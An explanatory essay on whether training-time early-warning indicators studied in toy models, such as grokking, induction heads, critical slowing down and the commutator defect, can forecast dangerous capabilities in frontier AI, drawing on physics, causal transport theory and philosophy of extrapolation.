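# Do early-warning indicators tested on toy models predict dangerous capabilities in frontier AI?

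## The question and the terms it needs

In research on how neural networks learn, an early-warning indicator is a quantity measured during training that changes before the network acquires some ability. Researchers are interested in such indicators because a language model's average error falls smoothly during training, while particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that if a little extra training can add a hazardous ability, tests of a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one. An indicator that changed before the ability appeared would give developers more time to respond.

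Researchers have demonstrated measurements of this kind most completely on very small networks that learn very simple tasks. Extending these results to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, means assuming that an indicator that gave warning of a known change in a small model will also give warning of a dangerous capability in a frontier model. This assumption is tempting partly because nobody can afford to test it directly. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and no one is going to train fifty of them to see how often the warnings are correct.

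### How developers make and use a language model

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections are its weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on examples. A language model is a neural network that processes text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). Most leading models use a design called the transformer.

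In pre-training, the first stage, developers train the network to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model. During pre-training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a series of checkpoints can later measure how the network's internals changed.

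Post-training is all the training after the initial training to predict text. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. People then use a system built around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat interface, web access and other software. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, so that it can work through a long job with little supervision. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, often measured in tokens. A model uses a lot of it when it writes out pages of intermediate reasoning before answering.

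What a model appears able to do depends on how it is tested. The same weights may fail a task when a tester asks once and pass it with tools and a hundred attempts. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. A poor score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework, its published plan for managing severe risks, requires stronger safeguards. Thresholds are stated as conditionals. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy biological or chemical weapons, then the developer will tighten security and monitor use in real time. Thresholds describe what a person could accomplish with the finished system, not anything inside the network.

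### Grokking and induction heads

A toy model is a network small enough to train many times, on a task simple enough that researchers know when an ability appears. A transition is a comparatively abrupt gain of an ability during training. Two transitions have become the standard cases for testing indicators.

Grokking occurs when a neural network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round at 97 as hours on a clock wrap round at twelve. They trained the network on part of each table and withheld the rest to test whether it had learned the rule or only memorised the answers. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes before 6. In their most striking example,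 a network with about 400,000 weights learned division from half the table. It answered nearly all its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but took close to 1,000,000 steps to do as well on the withheld questions, with very little sign of progress before step 100,000. Even on these tasks, the delay was typical only when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed generalisation at all. With more data, the two accuracies rose more or less together.

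The other transition is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component of a transformer that carries information from one position in the text to another. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, for example, it raises the probability that the next token is C. It does this for any tokens, even random ones, so it implements a small general procedure rather than storing a list of common phrases.

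The procedure needs two heads in different layers (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, records at each position which token came just before it, so the position that holds C also carries the information "preceded by B". The induction head, in a later layer, matches the current token, which is the second B, against those records. The match leads to C, and the head copies C towards the output. The induction head has nothing to match against without these records, so the previous-token head has to form first. Attention-only transformers, which keep the attention heads but drop the other processing layers, develop induction heads when they have two layers but not when they have one.

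Induction heads attracted attention because they form in the same short stretch of training in which language models become much better at in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. A plausible explanation for the abruptness is that the benefit arrives only once both of the two heads involved are in place. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) observe that presumably neither head reduces the network's errors on its own.

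### Indicators, lead time and false alarms

Smooth growth inside a network can therefore underlie a sudden jump in its behavior, and early warning depends on detecting that growth. An indicator is a quantity that researchers measure before an ability appears and that they claim predicts it. A precursor is an internal structure or simpler skill that forms before the ability and that the ability depends on. For example, the previous-token head is a precursor of induction, and a score for how strongly heads attend to the previous token is a candidate indicator. A precursor can be necessary without being sufficient, so an alarm tied to previous-token heads will go off in every run where those heads form, even if no induction head follows.

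Lead time is the interval between an indicator's alarm and the appearance of the ability. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that, in a two-layer model, the link between previous-token heads and induction heads grew gradually from about step 2,000, while most of the visible gain came after about step 8,500. The lead time could be up to about 6,500 steps, depending on how strong the link must be to trigger the alarm. A researcher who chooses that threshold after seeing the whole curve will make the indicator look better than it is.

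The false alarm rate is the share of runs in which the indicator fires but the ability never appears. Grokking shows how misleading a study can be without it. The crudest indicator is near-perfect accuracy on the training data. In the division example, this comes hundreds of thousands of steps before the network generalises, which is a long lead time. But Power and colleagues also trained networks on more complicated formulas, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. Those networks memorised the training data but failed to generalise in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table to learn from. The indicator fires in those runs too, so it is worthless as a warning. A study limited to runs that eventually grokked would miss these false alarms.

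A capability-blocked run is a training run that researchers design so that the ability cannot form, which means any alarm during it is false. Runs in which the ability could form but hasn't are a weaker check for false alarms, because a network that has not generalised after 100,000 steps might do so after a million. For induction heads, a one-layer attention-only transformer is an obvious candidate for a capability-blocked run.

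In a prospective test, researchers choose what to measure and what level should raise the alarm before they start the runs that will test this rule. Such tests are rare. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede behavioural ones are retrospective. Researchers analysed the mechanism after it had formed, derived a measurement from it, and then applied that measurement to checkpoints saved earlier in training. This can show that a signal was present, but not whether anyone would have recognised it at the time.

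### Three steps from a toy result to a frontier warning

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds for systems and conditions other than those studied. The inference from toy models to frontier hazards is a claim of external validity that combines three steps.

**From small models to large ones.** Grokking experiments differ from language-model pre-training in dataset size, the number of passes over the data and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. Barez and colleagues judge that no study has yet shown that the quantitative conclusions transfer to pre-training at scale. Grokking is also weaker on less artificial data. *Omnigrok* (2022) found it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was less dramatic than in arithmetic and the set-up was slightly non-standard. Induction heads carry over better to larger models. Olsson and colleagues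 saw the transition in language models of every size they examined, provided the model had more than one layer. But they describe their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as causal in small models and only correlational in large ones.

An indicator read from pre-training checkpoints describes a base model, but a threshold applies to whatever people can later do with the finished system. Post-training changes the weights, so an indicator could in principle be tracked through that stage, provided it still means the same thing there. Scaffolding and inference compute don't change the weights. When a developer adds a web browser or lets the model reason for longer, no training takes place, so no measurement of training can detect the change. A measurement of the base model might still forecast what better scaffolding will bring out, but a toy experiment without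 scaffolding gives no grounds for thinking so. This gap has widened recently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes improvements since January 2025 as coming increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute.

Continuing a repeated sequence is a single skill, and its mechanism is simple enough for researchers to draw on a page. Helping a novice make a biological weapon would require several skills, including recalling facts, troubleshooting lab work, planning, and judging which of the novice's mistakes matter. Nobody has a complete list of these skills or knows how good a model must be at each. Researchers also typically derive a progress measure (a number that tracks the growth of an internal mechanism) by studying the completed mechanism in a fully trained network. They can't do this for a hazard that no model yet poses, because there is no completed mechanism to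 study.

The inference fails if any one step fails. An indicator that carries over perfectly from a model with 400,000 weights to one with hundreds of billions is still no help if the dangerous ability appears only once the model is given tools. When the inference fails, the indicator may still work at the frontier, but the toy results give no reason to trust it. That reason has to come from bridging evidence, which means studies of intermediate cases that test whether a toy result still holds nearer the frontier.

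### Prompting a test or replacing one

How much evidence is enough depends on how a developer plans to use the indicator. The developer might run dangerous-capability evaluations earlier than planned if the indicator triggers an alarm. It might also use the absence of an alarm to justify continuing training, or releasing the model, without evaluations it would otherwise have run.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart these uses are. Let p be the chance that the capability appears in a given stretch of training, m the indicator's miss rate (the share of runs with the capability in which it stays quiet) and f its false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the capability is

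- after an alarm: p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]
- after silence: pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 10%, and that in toy models the indicator misses 20% of cases and has a false alarm rate of 10%. An alarm then raises the chance of a dangerous capability from 10% to 47%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 2.4%, so both results look useful. Now suppose that in frontier models the miss rate rises to 60% and the false alarm rate stays at 10%. An alarm still triples the chance, to 31%, which is ample reason to run some tests. But the absence of an alarm lowers it only to 7%, so the indicator can no longer substitute for testing.

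False alarms and misses also do unequal harm. If an indicator only adds tests to a fixed schedule, a false alarm wastes an evaluation, and a miss leaves the developer where it would have been without the indicator. The indicator still has to do better than testing at regular intervals, and one that fires constantly does not. If developers cancel tests when the indicator doesn't fire, a miss can let a dangerous model through untested. Researchers have weighed a similar imbalance in the narrower problem of forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular piece of its training data. Barez and colleagues recount that Biderman and colleagues argued for catching as many true cases as possible, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm only wastes a trial run that takes little compute.

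A developer that wants to skip tests needs to know the miss rate in large models, in the finished system, and for every way the hazard could arise. Toy experiments can measure a miss rate precisely, but only for one skill in a small network without tools.

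## What theory says about when a warning signal carries over

An indicator tested on toy networks could still be reliable at the frontier if there were a general reason for a warning to come before a change. Critical slowing down provides such a reason in some physical and biological systems, which recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. An observer can detect the slowdown without knowing what change is coming. If neural networks gained abilities in the same way, developers could watch for the slowdown without first working out the mechanism of each dangerous capability.

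### Critical slowing down

Picture a marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking. In a steep bowl the marble rolls back to the bottom quickly. In a shallow one it wanders further and takes longer to return. The simplest equation for this behavior is

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here x is the distance from the resting state, λ is the rate at which the system returns to rest, and σ is the strength of the shaking. The term dW is a random push with mean zero and variance dt, independent of all earlier pushes.

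The variance of x follows from a balance. In a short time dt, the pull towards rest lowers the average of x² by 2λ dt times its current value, while the random pushes raise it by σ² dt. The average stops changing when the two are equal, which gives

variance = σ²/(2λ)

Autocorrelation is the correlation between x now and x a time Δt later. Without any shaking, x would shrink by a factor of e^(−λΔt) over that time. The pushes in between average to zero and have nothing to do with where x started, so they add scatter without changing the expected value, and

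autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

Suppose λ falls from 1 to 0.1 while σ stays the same, and an observer takes one reading per unit of time. The variance rises from 0.5σ² to 5σ², and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Both changes happen while the average of x is still zero, which is why they could serve as a warning.

This is hard to apply to a training run because autocorrelation also depends on the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. That weakens the shaking, much of which comes from the random choice of examples at each step, but it also slows the network's return to rest because every corrective step is smaller. A tenfold cut in the learning rate can therefore raise the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.90 even when no transition is approaching.

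An observer also has to measure the right direction, meaning the right combination of weights, because a network has at least thousands of weights and the slowdown may affect only one combination. If 1,000 independent directions all start with λ = 1 and one of them falls to 0.1, the total variance rises from 500σ² to 504.5σ², or less than 1%. Searching for the direction with the largest fluctuations might find the slow one, if there are enough readings and no unrelated direction was already slow.

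### Jumps without a slowdown

All of this assumes that λ falls towards zero before the change, as it must in a continuous transition. For example, the system dx/dt = rx − x³ rests at zero while r is negative, and after a small disturbance it returns there at the rate −r. The return slows as r rises towards zero. Once r is positive, the system settles at a distance of √r from its old resting place. This distance grows from zero, so the new state develops continuously out of the old one, which can only happen if the rate of return to the old state first falls to zero.

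A first-order transition is a jump between two separate stable states, as when water boils. The old state can still be perfectly stable when the system leaves it. To see this, let the marble roll on a surface of height

V(x) = ax²/2 − x⁴ + x⁶/2

The curvature at x = 0 is a, so λ = a there. When a is large, the surface has a single dip, at zero. When a drops below 4/3, two more dips appear, one on each side. They are as deep as the middle one at a = 1, and deeper when a is smaller. Given enough shaking and enough time, the marble will switch to an outer dip somewhere around a = 1, where λ is still 1. If a started at 2, the variance has only doubled by then and the autocorrelation has risen from 0.14 to 0.37, so an observer waiting for λ to approach zero would miss the jump.

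First-order jumps do sometimes come with a warning. If the shaking is very weak, the marble stays in the middle dip until a is close to zero and the dip disappears. λ then falls to zero even though the change that follows is sudden, a pattern ecologists have looked for in the field. So we can't tell from the abruptness of a learning curve whether a generic indicator will work. That depends on whether the old state weakens before the system leaves it.

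A learning curve may also look flat when the network is not in a stable state. Suppose the strength of a useful mechanism inside the network, x, starts at a millionth of its maximum and grows according to dx/dt = x(1 − x). It takes 9.2 units of time to reach 1% and another 4.6 to reach 50%, so a plot of x looks flat for the first two-thirds of that time. Critical slowing down would not appear, because there is no stable state to weaken. But the logarithm of x rises steadily from the start, so a researcher who knew which quantity to measure could see the ability coming well in advance.

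### Whether grokking is a jump

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that grokking is a first-order phase transition. Rubin and colleagues studied one network learning a cubic polynomial and another learning modular addition. They trained both by gradient descent with added noise until the statistics of the weights settled down. They then reduced each network to one or two numbers that describe how closely a hidden neuron's weights match a useful feature of the target, and calculated how probable each degree of match was.

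With little data or a lot of noise, the most probable match between a neuron and the feature is zero. With more data or less noise, a second, separate group of values becomes more probable, until the network enters a mixed phase in which some neurons have learned the feature and the rest have not. Rubin and colleagues compare the neurons that have learned it to droplets forming in vapour. With still more data or less noise, all the neurons learn the feature. In simulations of the cubic task, with 200 networks at each size, the change came at a noise level of about 0.18 and was sharper in larger networks. For addition modulo 401, the researchers calculated that the mixed phase begins at a noise level of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and that the error shrinks by 30% between those levels.

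Rubin and colleagues do not discuss critical slowing down, but their equations imply that fluctuations need not grow before a transition. In the modular addition model, the curvature around zero match stays constant as the transition approaches, and only a higher-order term changes. A typical neuron's variance is therefore no larger just before the transition than long before, so it gives no warning. In the cubic model the fluctuations do grow beforehand, but along directions relevant to the target, which an observer can't identify without knowing what the network is about to learn.

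The number of exceptional neurons does change in advance. A few appear near the new state before it takes over, although they are extremely rare in large networks. Rubin and colleagues suggest that such outliers, in the weights or the neurons' inputs, might show when a network is close to grokking. They propose looking along the main directions in which the network's internal responses vary. This indicator comes from a theory of the mechanism, and they leave testing it to future work.

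Rubin and colleagues' calculation also doesn't cover the path a training run takes. They vary the amount of data, the noise and the width of the network, and they let every network settle. A developer watches a single network change over time and never lets it settle. The analogy is still reasonable, because networks often respond to more training much as they respond to more data.

It is also uncertain whether grokking in practical networks is first-order. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested the idea with a method from condensed-matter physics. A genuine phase transition keeps getting sharper as a system grows, while a smooth crossover stops sharpening at some point. They trained the same small transformer on modular addition with 13 different primes as the modulus, treating the prime as the system's size. For each prime, they tried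 10 training fractions (the share of the addition table used for training), with 50 random starts each. They measured how concentrated the variation in the network's internal representations was in five leading directions.

The curves for different primes crossed near a common training fraction of 39%. The spread between random starts kept growing with the prime, and a power law fitted that growth better than a curve that levels off. The difference in AIC, a standard score for comparing fits, was 11.4 at first and 16.8 in a follow-up with primes up to 397. The larger difference is strong evidence against the levelling-off curve, but Bi and colleagues tried no other alternative. They call the type of transition unresolved. The initial runs suggested a continuous transition. In the follow-up, a statistic for the two largest primes suggested a first-order jump, but the networks' final states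 formed one cluster rather than the two expected if two states coexisted. The measurements describe how runs ended, so they can't show what an observer would have seen during training.

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, offers a rival account in which the change is continuous. Wang measured how far a disturbance spreads through the gradient (the signal that tells each weight how to change) and how this reach grows with network size. The exponent of that growth rose from 0.90 before the transition to 1.20 after it. The main experiments used networks of 81 to 2,001 weights learning XOR, a logical function with four possible inputs. The networks were trained and tested on the same four inputs, so these experiments could not show delayed generalisation, although Wang cites a companion study that found the same pattern in modular addition.

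Even if Wang is right, a developer would find the exponent hard to use as a warning, because calculating it took networks of eight different sizes and can't be done from a single large run. Wang also found that the weights briefly became more concentrated in a few large values, but this concentration peaked within ten passes through the data before or after the transition, so it marks the transition but gives little or no warning of it.

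Theory therefore does not settle whether variance and autocorrelation should work as warning signals, even for grokking, the toy transition researchers have studied most. This uncertainty does not affect indicators that directly track the growth of the relevant mechanism.

### Many abrupt gains in one smooth curve

The average loss (the network's prediction error) is the measurement developers follow most closely, and it is easy to assume that a large change in ability would show up there. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give a reason why it might not. They suppose that what a network learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that each piece is either learned or not. Some pieces are useful far more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. Finally, they suppose that the frequencies follow a power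 law, so that the share of examples on which the kth piece helps is

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Learning a piece lowers the loss by a fixed amount on the examples that need it. After the network has learned n pieces, the excess loss is proportional to the sum of p_k over the pieces it still lacks, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If the time to learn a piece is proportional to 1/p_k, the excess loss after S training steps is proportional to S^(−α/(α+1)). This curve is smooth even though the loss on the examples that need a given piece drops suddenly when the network learns it.

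Michaud and colleagues checked this on a toy task with 500 subtasks, each of which asked whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s was odd or even. The loss on any one subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss declined smoothly. They set α to 0.4, so the most common subtask accounts for about a third of the examples and the hundredth most common for about one in 1,800. Mastering the hundredth completely lowers the average loss by roughly 0.05% of its starting value, which is too little to notice on a plot. If a piece this rare were the last thing missing from a dangerous capability, the loss curve would give no sign that the model had learned it.

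If the pieces in this model are independent, a measurement inside the network that is tied to one piece would not help predict the next. A successful warning for subtask 40 would be no reason to expect a warning for subtask 41 unless the measurement tracked something the two had in common. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a skill's arrival by estimating how often the skill would help in predicting the training text. In their model, arrival time is inversely proportional to that frequency, so a twofold error in the estimate produces a twofold error in the forecast. The forecast would cover only what a network learns from predicting text.

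How well this describes real language models is uncertain. Michaud and colleagues measured how well models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, predicted individual tokens at sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion weights. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, as the theory predicts, but on most it improved at several sizes. This could mean that most predictions draw on many pieces, or that there are no separate pieces and learning is gradual throughout. With only one run at each size, they could not rule out that some of the sharp drops were noise. They also acknowledge that the pieces may depend on one another. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the model and suggests that networks learn the pieces gradually and in parallel. That would be better for early warning, because researchers could measure a half-learned piece.

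### When a result transports

Physics and learning theory address whether a signal should exist. Whether a result from one population holds in another is a more general problem, and statisticians have a formal treatment of it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, start with a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the solution is to take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's mix of ages. For an indicator, the same formula in simple form is

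P*(event | indicator) = Σz P(event | indicator, z) P*(z)

The asterisk marks the target population, here frontier systems, and z stands for the factors that differ between the two populations. The first term inside the sum comes from the toy study and the second from the target.

In a made-up example, z is weight decay, which is either strong or weak. In toy runs, the ability follows an alarm 90% of the time under strong weight decay and 30% of the time under weak. A study split evenly between the two settings would report 60%. If only a tenth of the target runs use strong weight decay, the correct figure for them is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 36%. Pearl and Bareinboim derive their formula for treatments that an experimenter imposes, but researchers only observe an indicator, so strictly the weights should come from the target runs in which the alarm fires. These weights equal P*(z) only if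 the alarm is equally likely to fire at every value of z.

The formula is valid only if z captures every difference that matters. Grokking experiments and frontier training differ in many ways, and nobody has a complete list of which differences affect an indicator. Matching on a proxy for one of those differences can also mislead. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. If people in New York acquire those skills younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same score will differ in age. Matching a toy network to a frontier model by loss could fail in the same way, because a mechanism may be further developed in one than in the other even when their losses are equal.

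The formula also requires that every value of z found in the target occurred in the original study. A toy study with no post-training and no tools fails this requirement, because it has no data from which to estimate the formula's term for systems with both. If 80% of the target systems have both, the toy data leave a range of possible answers 80 percentage points wide. Nearly every frontier system that people use has had post-training, so in practice the range runs from 0 to 100%. Running the toy experiment thousands more times would not narrow the range. The study would have to include toy networks with post-training and tools, or someone would have to argue that these make no difference to the relation between the alarm and the ability.

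An argument that a warning signal carries over has to be about causes. Pearl and Bareinboim show that two situations can produce identical data but need different formulas for carrying a result from one population to the other, because researchers can't tell from the data which mechanism differs. In their diagrams, researchers mark every variable whose mechanism might differ. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming its mechanism is the same in both populations, and if researchers have to mark every variable, nothing carries over.

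Acting on an indicator can also change how well it predicts. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of cholesterol. Once it is accepted as a predictor of heart disease, drug companies look for ways to lower it directly, and the old relation between cholesterol and disease may not hold for people who take their drugs. Similarly, a developer who adjusted training whenever an indicator rose might lower the indicator without changing the capability.

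### The extrapolator's circle

Pearl and Bareinboim assume that researchers already know which mechanisms the two populations share. The philosopher Daniel Steel asks how they could find out. In *Across the Boundaries*, his book on extrapolation in biology and social science, he rejects the simple policy of assuming that a result carries over unless researchers know of a reason it wouldn't. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this policy makes extrapolation easiest to justify where researchers know least.

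The alternative is to show that the model and the target are alike in the relevant ways, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. People study a model because they can't study the target properly. But to show that the model is suitable, they seem to need detailed knowledge of how the target works, and if they had that knowledge, they wouldn't need the model. In frontier AI, a developer would have to watch a capability appear in frontier models to be sure that an indicator warns of it, and by then the warning would come too late to be useful.

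Steel replies that researchers need to know only part of the causal chain in the target. In his method, comparative process tracing, they work out the full chain in the model, identify the steps where the target is most likely to differ, and compare the model and target at those steps. Late steps are especially informative because a difference earlier in the chain often shows up there too.

His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to cause cancer in mice. Researchers needed to know which animal humans resemble. All three species process the poison in much the same way in the first phase of metabolism, so comparing that phase alone gives no reason to prefer the rat as a model. In the second phase, mice neutralise the poison very effectively, but rats and humans do not. Evidence from later steps also favoured the rat, because the poison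 caused a characteristic kind of mutation both in live rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers could therefore conclude, without a trial on people, that the rat was the better model.

This reply works fairly well for frontier models in one respect, because a developer can look inside a half-trained network and check whether a precursor has formed, without waiting for the ability it supports. For induction heads, the developer would check whether previous-token heads form first in the large model, and whether the induction heads read from them as they do in the small one. This is the kind of partial comparison Steel has in mind.

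In other respects, frontier AI is a harder case than aflatoxin. Researchers already knew from population studies that people exposed to aflatoxin had more cancer, but they lacked proof that it was the cause. No such records exist for a capability that no system has yet shown. Steel's method also starts from a complete chain of steps in the model, and nobody has built a toy model of a capability such as assistance with weapons development in which a researcher could trace those steps. Finally, post-training and scaffolding come after the latest step visible in a base model, so that step is not late in the chain that leads to a dangerous capability.

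In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, Guala (2010) calls Steel's account the best available but concludes that some extrapolations may be sound without tracing mechanisms. We could perhaps trust an indicator that had worked on a long series of increasingly large and varied systems, even if nobody understood why it worked. The case for trusting it would weaken with each new kind of difference between those systems and the next one.

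### Shared mechanisms and similar curves

Theory best supports transfer between systems that share a mechanism. If a large model continues repeated text using the same two-step process as a small one, an indicator that tracks that process should give warning in both. The lead time and the alarm threshold might still change with model size, so a developer would have to measure them again.

Similar learning curves are much weaker grounds for expecting a warning signal to carry over. A flat stretch followed by a steep rise could come from a resting state losing stability, a jump between two stable states, or steady growth from a tiny beginning, and each calls for a different indicator. The scoring method may also produce some steep rises, although researchers disagree about how many. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that a sudden gain on a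 benchmark does not establish emergence in the scientific sense, which would require evidence that the network had reorganised internally in a way that allows a new and simpler description of it.

They also give a reason to be cautious about borrowing from physics. The best theoretical argument for a generic warning signal is that very different materials can behave alike near a continuous transition, because the details of their particles stop mattering. The details might matter much more in a neural network, because training adjusts each weight individually to fit a complicated body of data, whereas a fluid consists of enormous numbers of nearly identical molecules that follow simple rules.

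In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and recorded when its output turned from fragments into proper words. Several of their statistics shifted together at that point, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. They suggest that shifts like this are a general feature of language model training. But their statistics describe the model's output, so they can't show whether the internal change is the same kind of event as grokking, or as a larger model gaining an ability.

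A shared mechanism can also produce quite different curves. Power and colleagues' networks, for example, generalised without the long delay when they were trained on more of the arithmetic table. If those networks learned the same procedure as the ones that grokked, an indicator based on that procedure should work for both, while one that detects the end of a long plateau would miss the networks that had no plateau. Experiments could check this by testing each indicator on runs with the same mechanism but different curves, and on runs with similar curves but different mechanisms.

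## Experiments on toy models: grokking and induction heads

An indicator that tracks a mechanism is easiest to build when researchers know exactly what the mechanism is. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the addition table. The network soon memorised those examples but took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to generalise to the rest.

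They then worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Standard trigonometric identities turn these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b). The network scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct sum. A single frequency would leave little room for error, because the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the correct answer.

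Knowing this, the researchers defined two progress measures. For restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output and measured the error. For excluded loss, they removed only those five frequencies and measured the error on the training examples. Removing them hardly affects a network that has only memorised its examples, because memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies.

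Excluded loss began to rise at around epoch 1,400, so by then the network was starting to use the circular method even on examples it had memorised. The test loss stayed flat for another 8,000 epochs, then dropped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. Barez and colleagues describe a related explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising mechanism competes with a generalising one that weight decay favours because it is more efficient. That explanation correctly predicted two new effects, so the evidence for it goes beyond fitting known results.

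Nobody could have used restricted or excluded loss as a warning during the original run, because calculating them requires the five frequencies, which came from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how unevenly the weights were spread over all the frequencies, which doesn't require knowing the right five. This unevenness rose sharply only in the final phase, as test loss dropped. They acknowledge that their measures were specific to one task and that none could predict when the transition would happen. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) adapted restricted and excluded loss to other group operations (rules for combining things such as rotations or permutations). Grokking again came only after restricted loss had started to fall, but the measures still depended on first working out the algorithm.

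### The commutator defect

Researchers can calculate the commutator defect without knowing anything about the mechanism. Xu (2026) measured it on modular arithmetic in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, and a follow-up, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), extended the work to two other tasks.

To calculate it, take the current weights θ and two random batches of training examples, A and B. Adjust the weights using A and then B. Go back to θ and do the same with B first:

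θ_AB = θ − ηg_A(θ) − ηg_B(θ − ηg_A(θ))

θ_BA = θ − ηg_B(θ) − ηg_A(θ − ηg_B(θ))

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches, and η is the step size. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the two steps taken from θ:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

If the loss surface has a constant slope, the gradients are the same everywhere, so the order of the steps makes no difference and D is zero. On a curved surface, the first step changes the gradient that determines the second, so the two orders end at different points. Xu therefore treats D as a measure of curvature that takes little compute, and a rise in D as a sign that the loss surface around the weights is changing shape.

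Memorisation alone could account for part of a rise in D, because gradients tend to shrink once a network has memorised its training data. For small steps, θ_AB − θ_BA is approximately η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where H_A and H_B describe the curvature of the loss on each batch. The numerator of D therefore contains the gradient once, while the denominator contains it twice. If both gradients shrink tenfold and the curvature stays the same, D rises tenfold. The curvature may shrink too, which would lower D, and only measurements could show which effect is larger.

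Xu's alarm goes off when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training. The three tasks used different kinds of transformer. In modular arithmetic, the network combined two numbers modulo 97. In SCAN, which tests whether networks can recombine familiar words, the network turned commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, the network trained on only 50 strings of brackets and gave the nesting depth at each position in a string.

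| Task | Weights | Runs in the fit | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 290,000 | 43 | 1.27 |
| SCAN | 1.5 million | 11 | 1.18 |
| Dyck | 150,000 | 14 | 1.13 |

The exponent comes from fitting the lead time to the step at which the network grokked:

lead time = C × (grokking step)^α

An exponent above 1 means that the lead time is a larger share of training in networks that take longer to grok. At the slowest learning rates, the alarm came within about the first 5% of the time to grokking. In arithmetic at the standard learning rate, it came 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking in all 12 runs that grokked. It also came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, and the other had no alarm. For Dyck, Xu reports a positive lead in 15 runs in some places and 14 in others, but the run-by-run results list 15.

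These alarms give long advance warning that a model may grok, but they are little help in predicting when. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 1,500, but one run grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In three Dyck runs with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 200, and grokking followed at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

The power law doesn't solve this problem, because it requires the grokking step as an input, and that is what an observer wants to predict. It also can't hold for long runs. The slowest SCAN run grokked at step 115,000, but the fitted formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm well before training began. The claim that warning improves in slower runs is less secure for Dyck than for the other tasks. The Dyck exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so the data are compatible with an exponent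 of 1, and an earlier fit to three learning rates gave 0.91.

The headline results may undercount misses. Four arithmetic operations grokked at all six learning rates, with three random starts at each rate, for a total of 72 runs, but the fit included only the 43 with a detectable alarm. Many of the others probably used high learning rates, where Xu found that the alarm and grokking tended to coincide.

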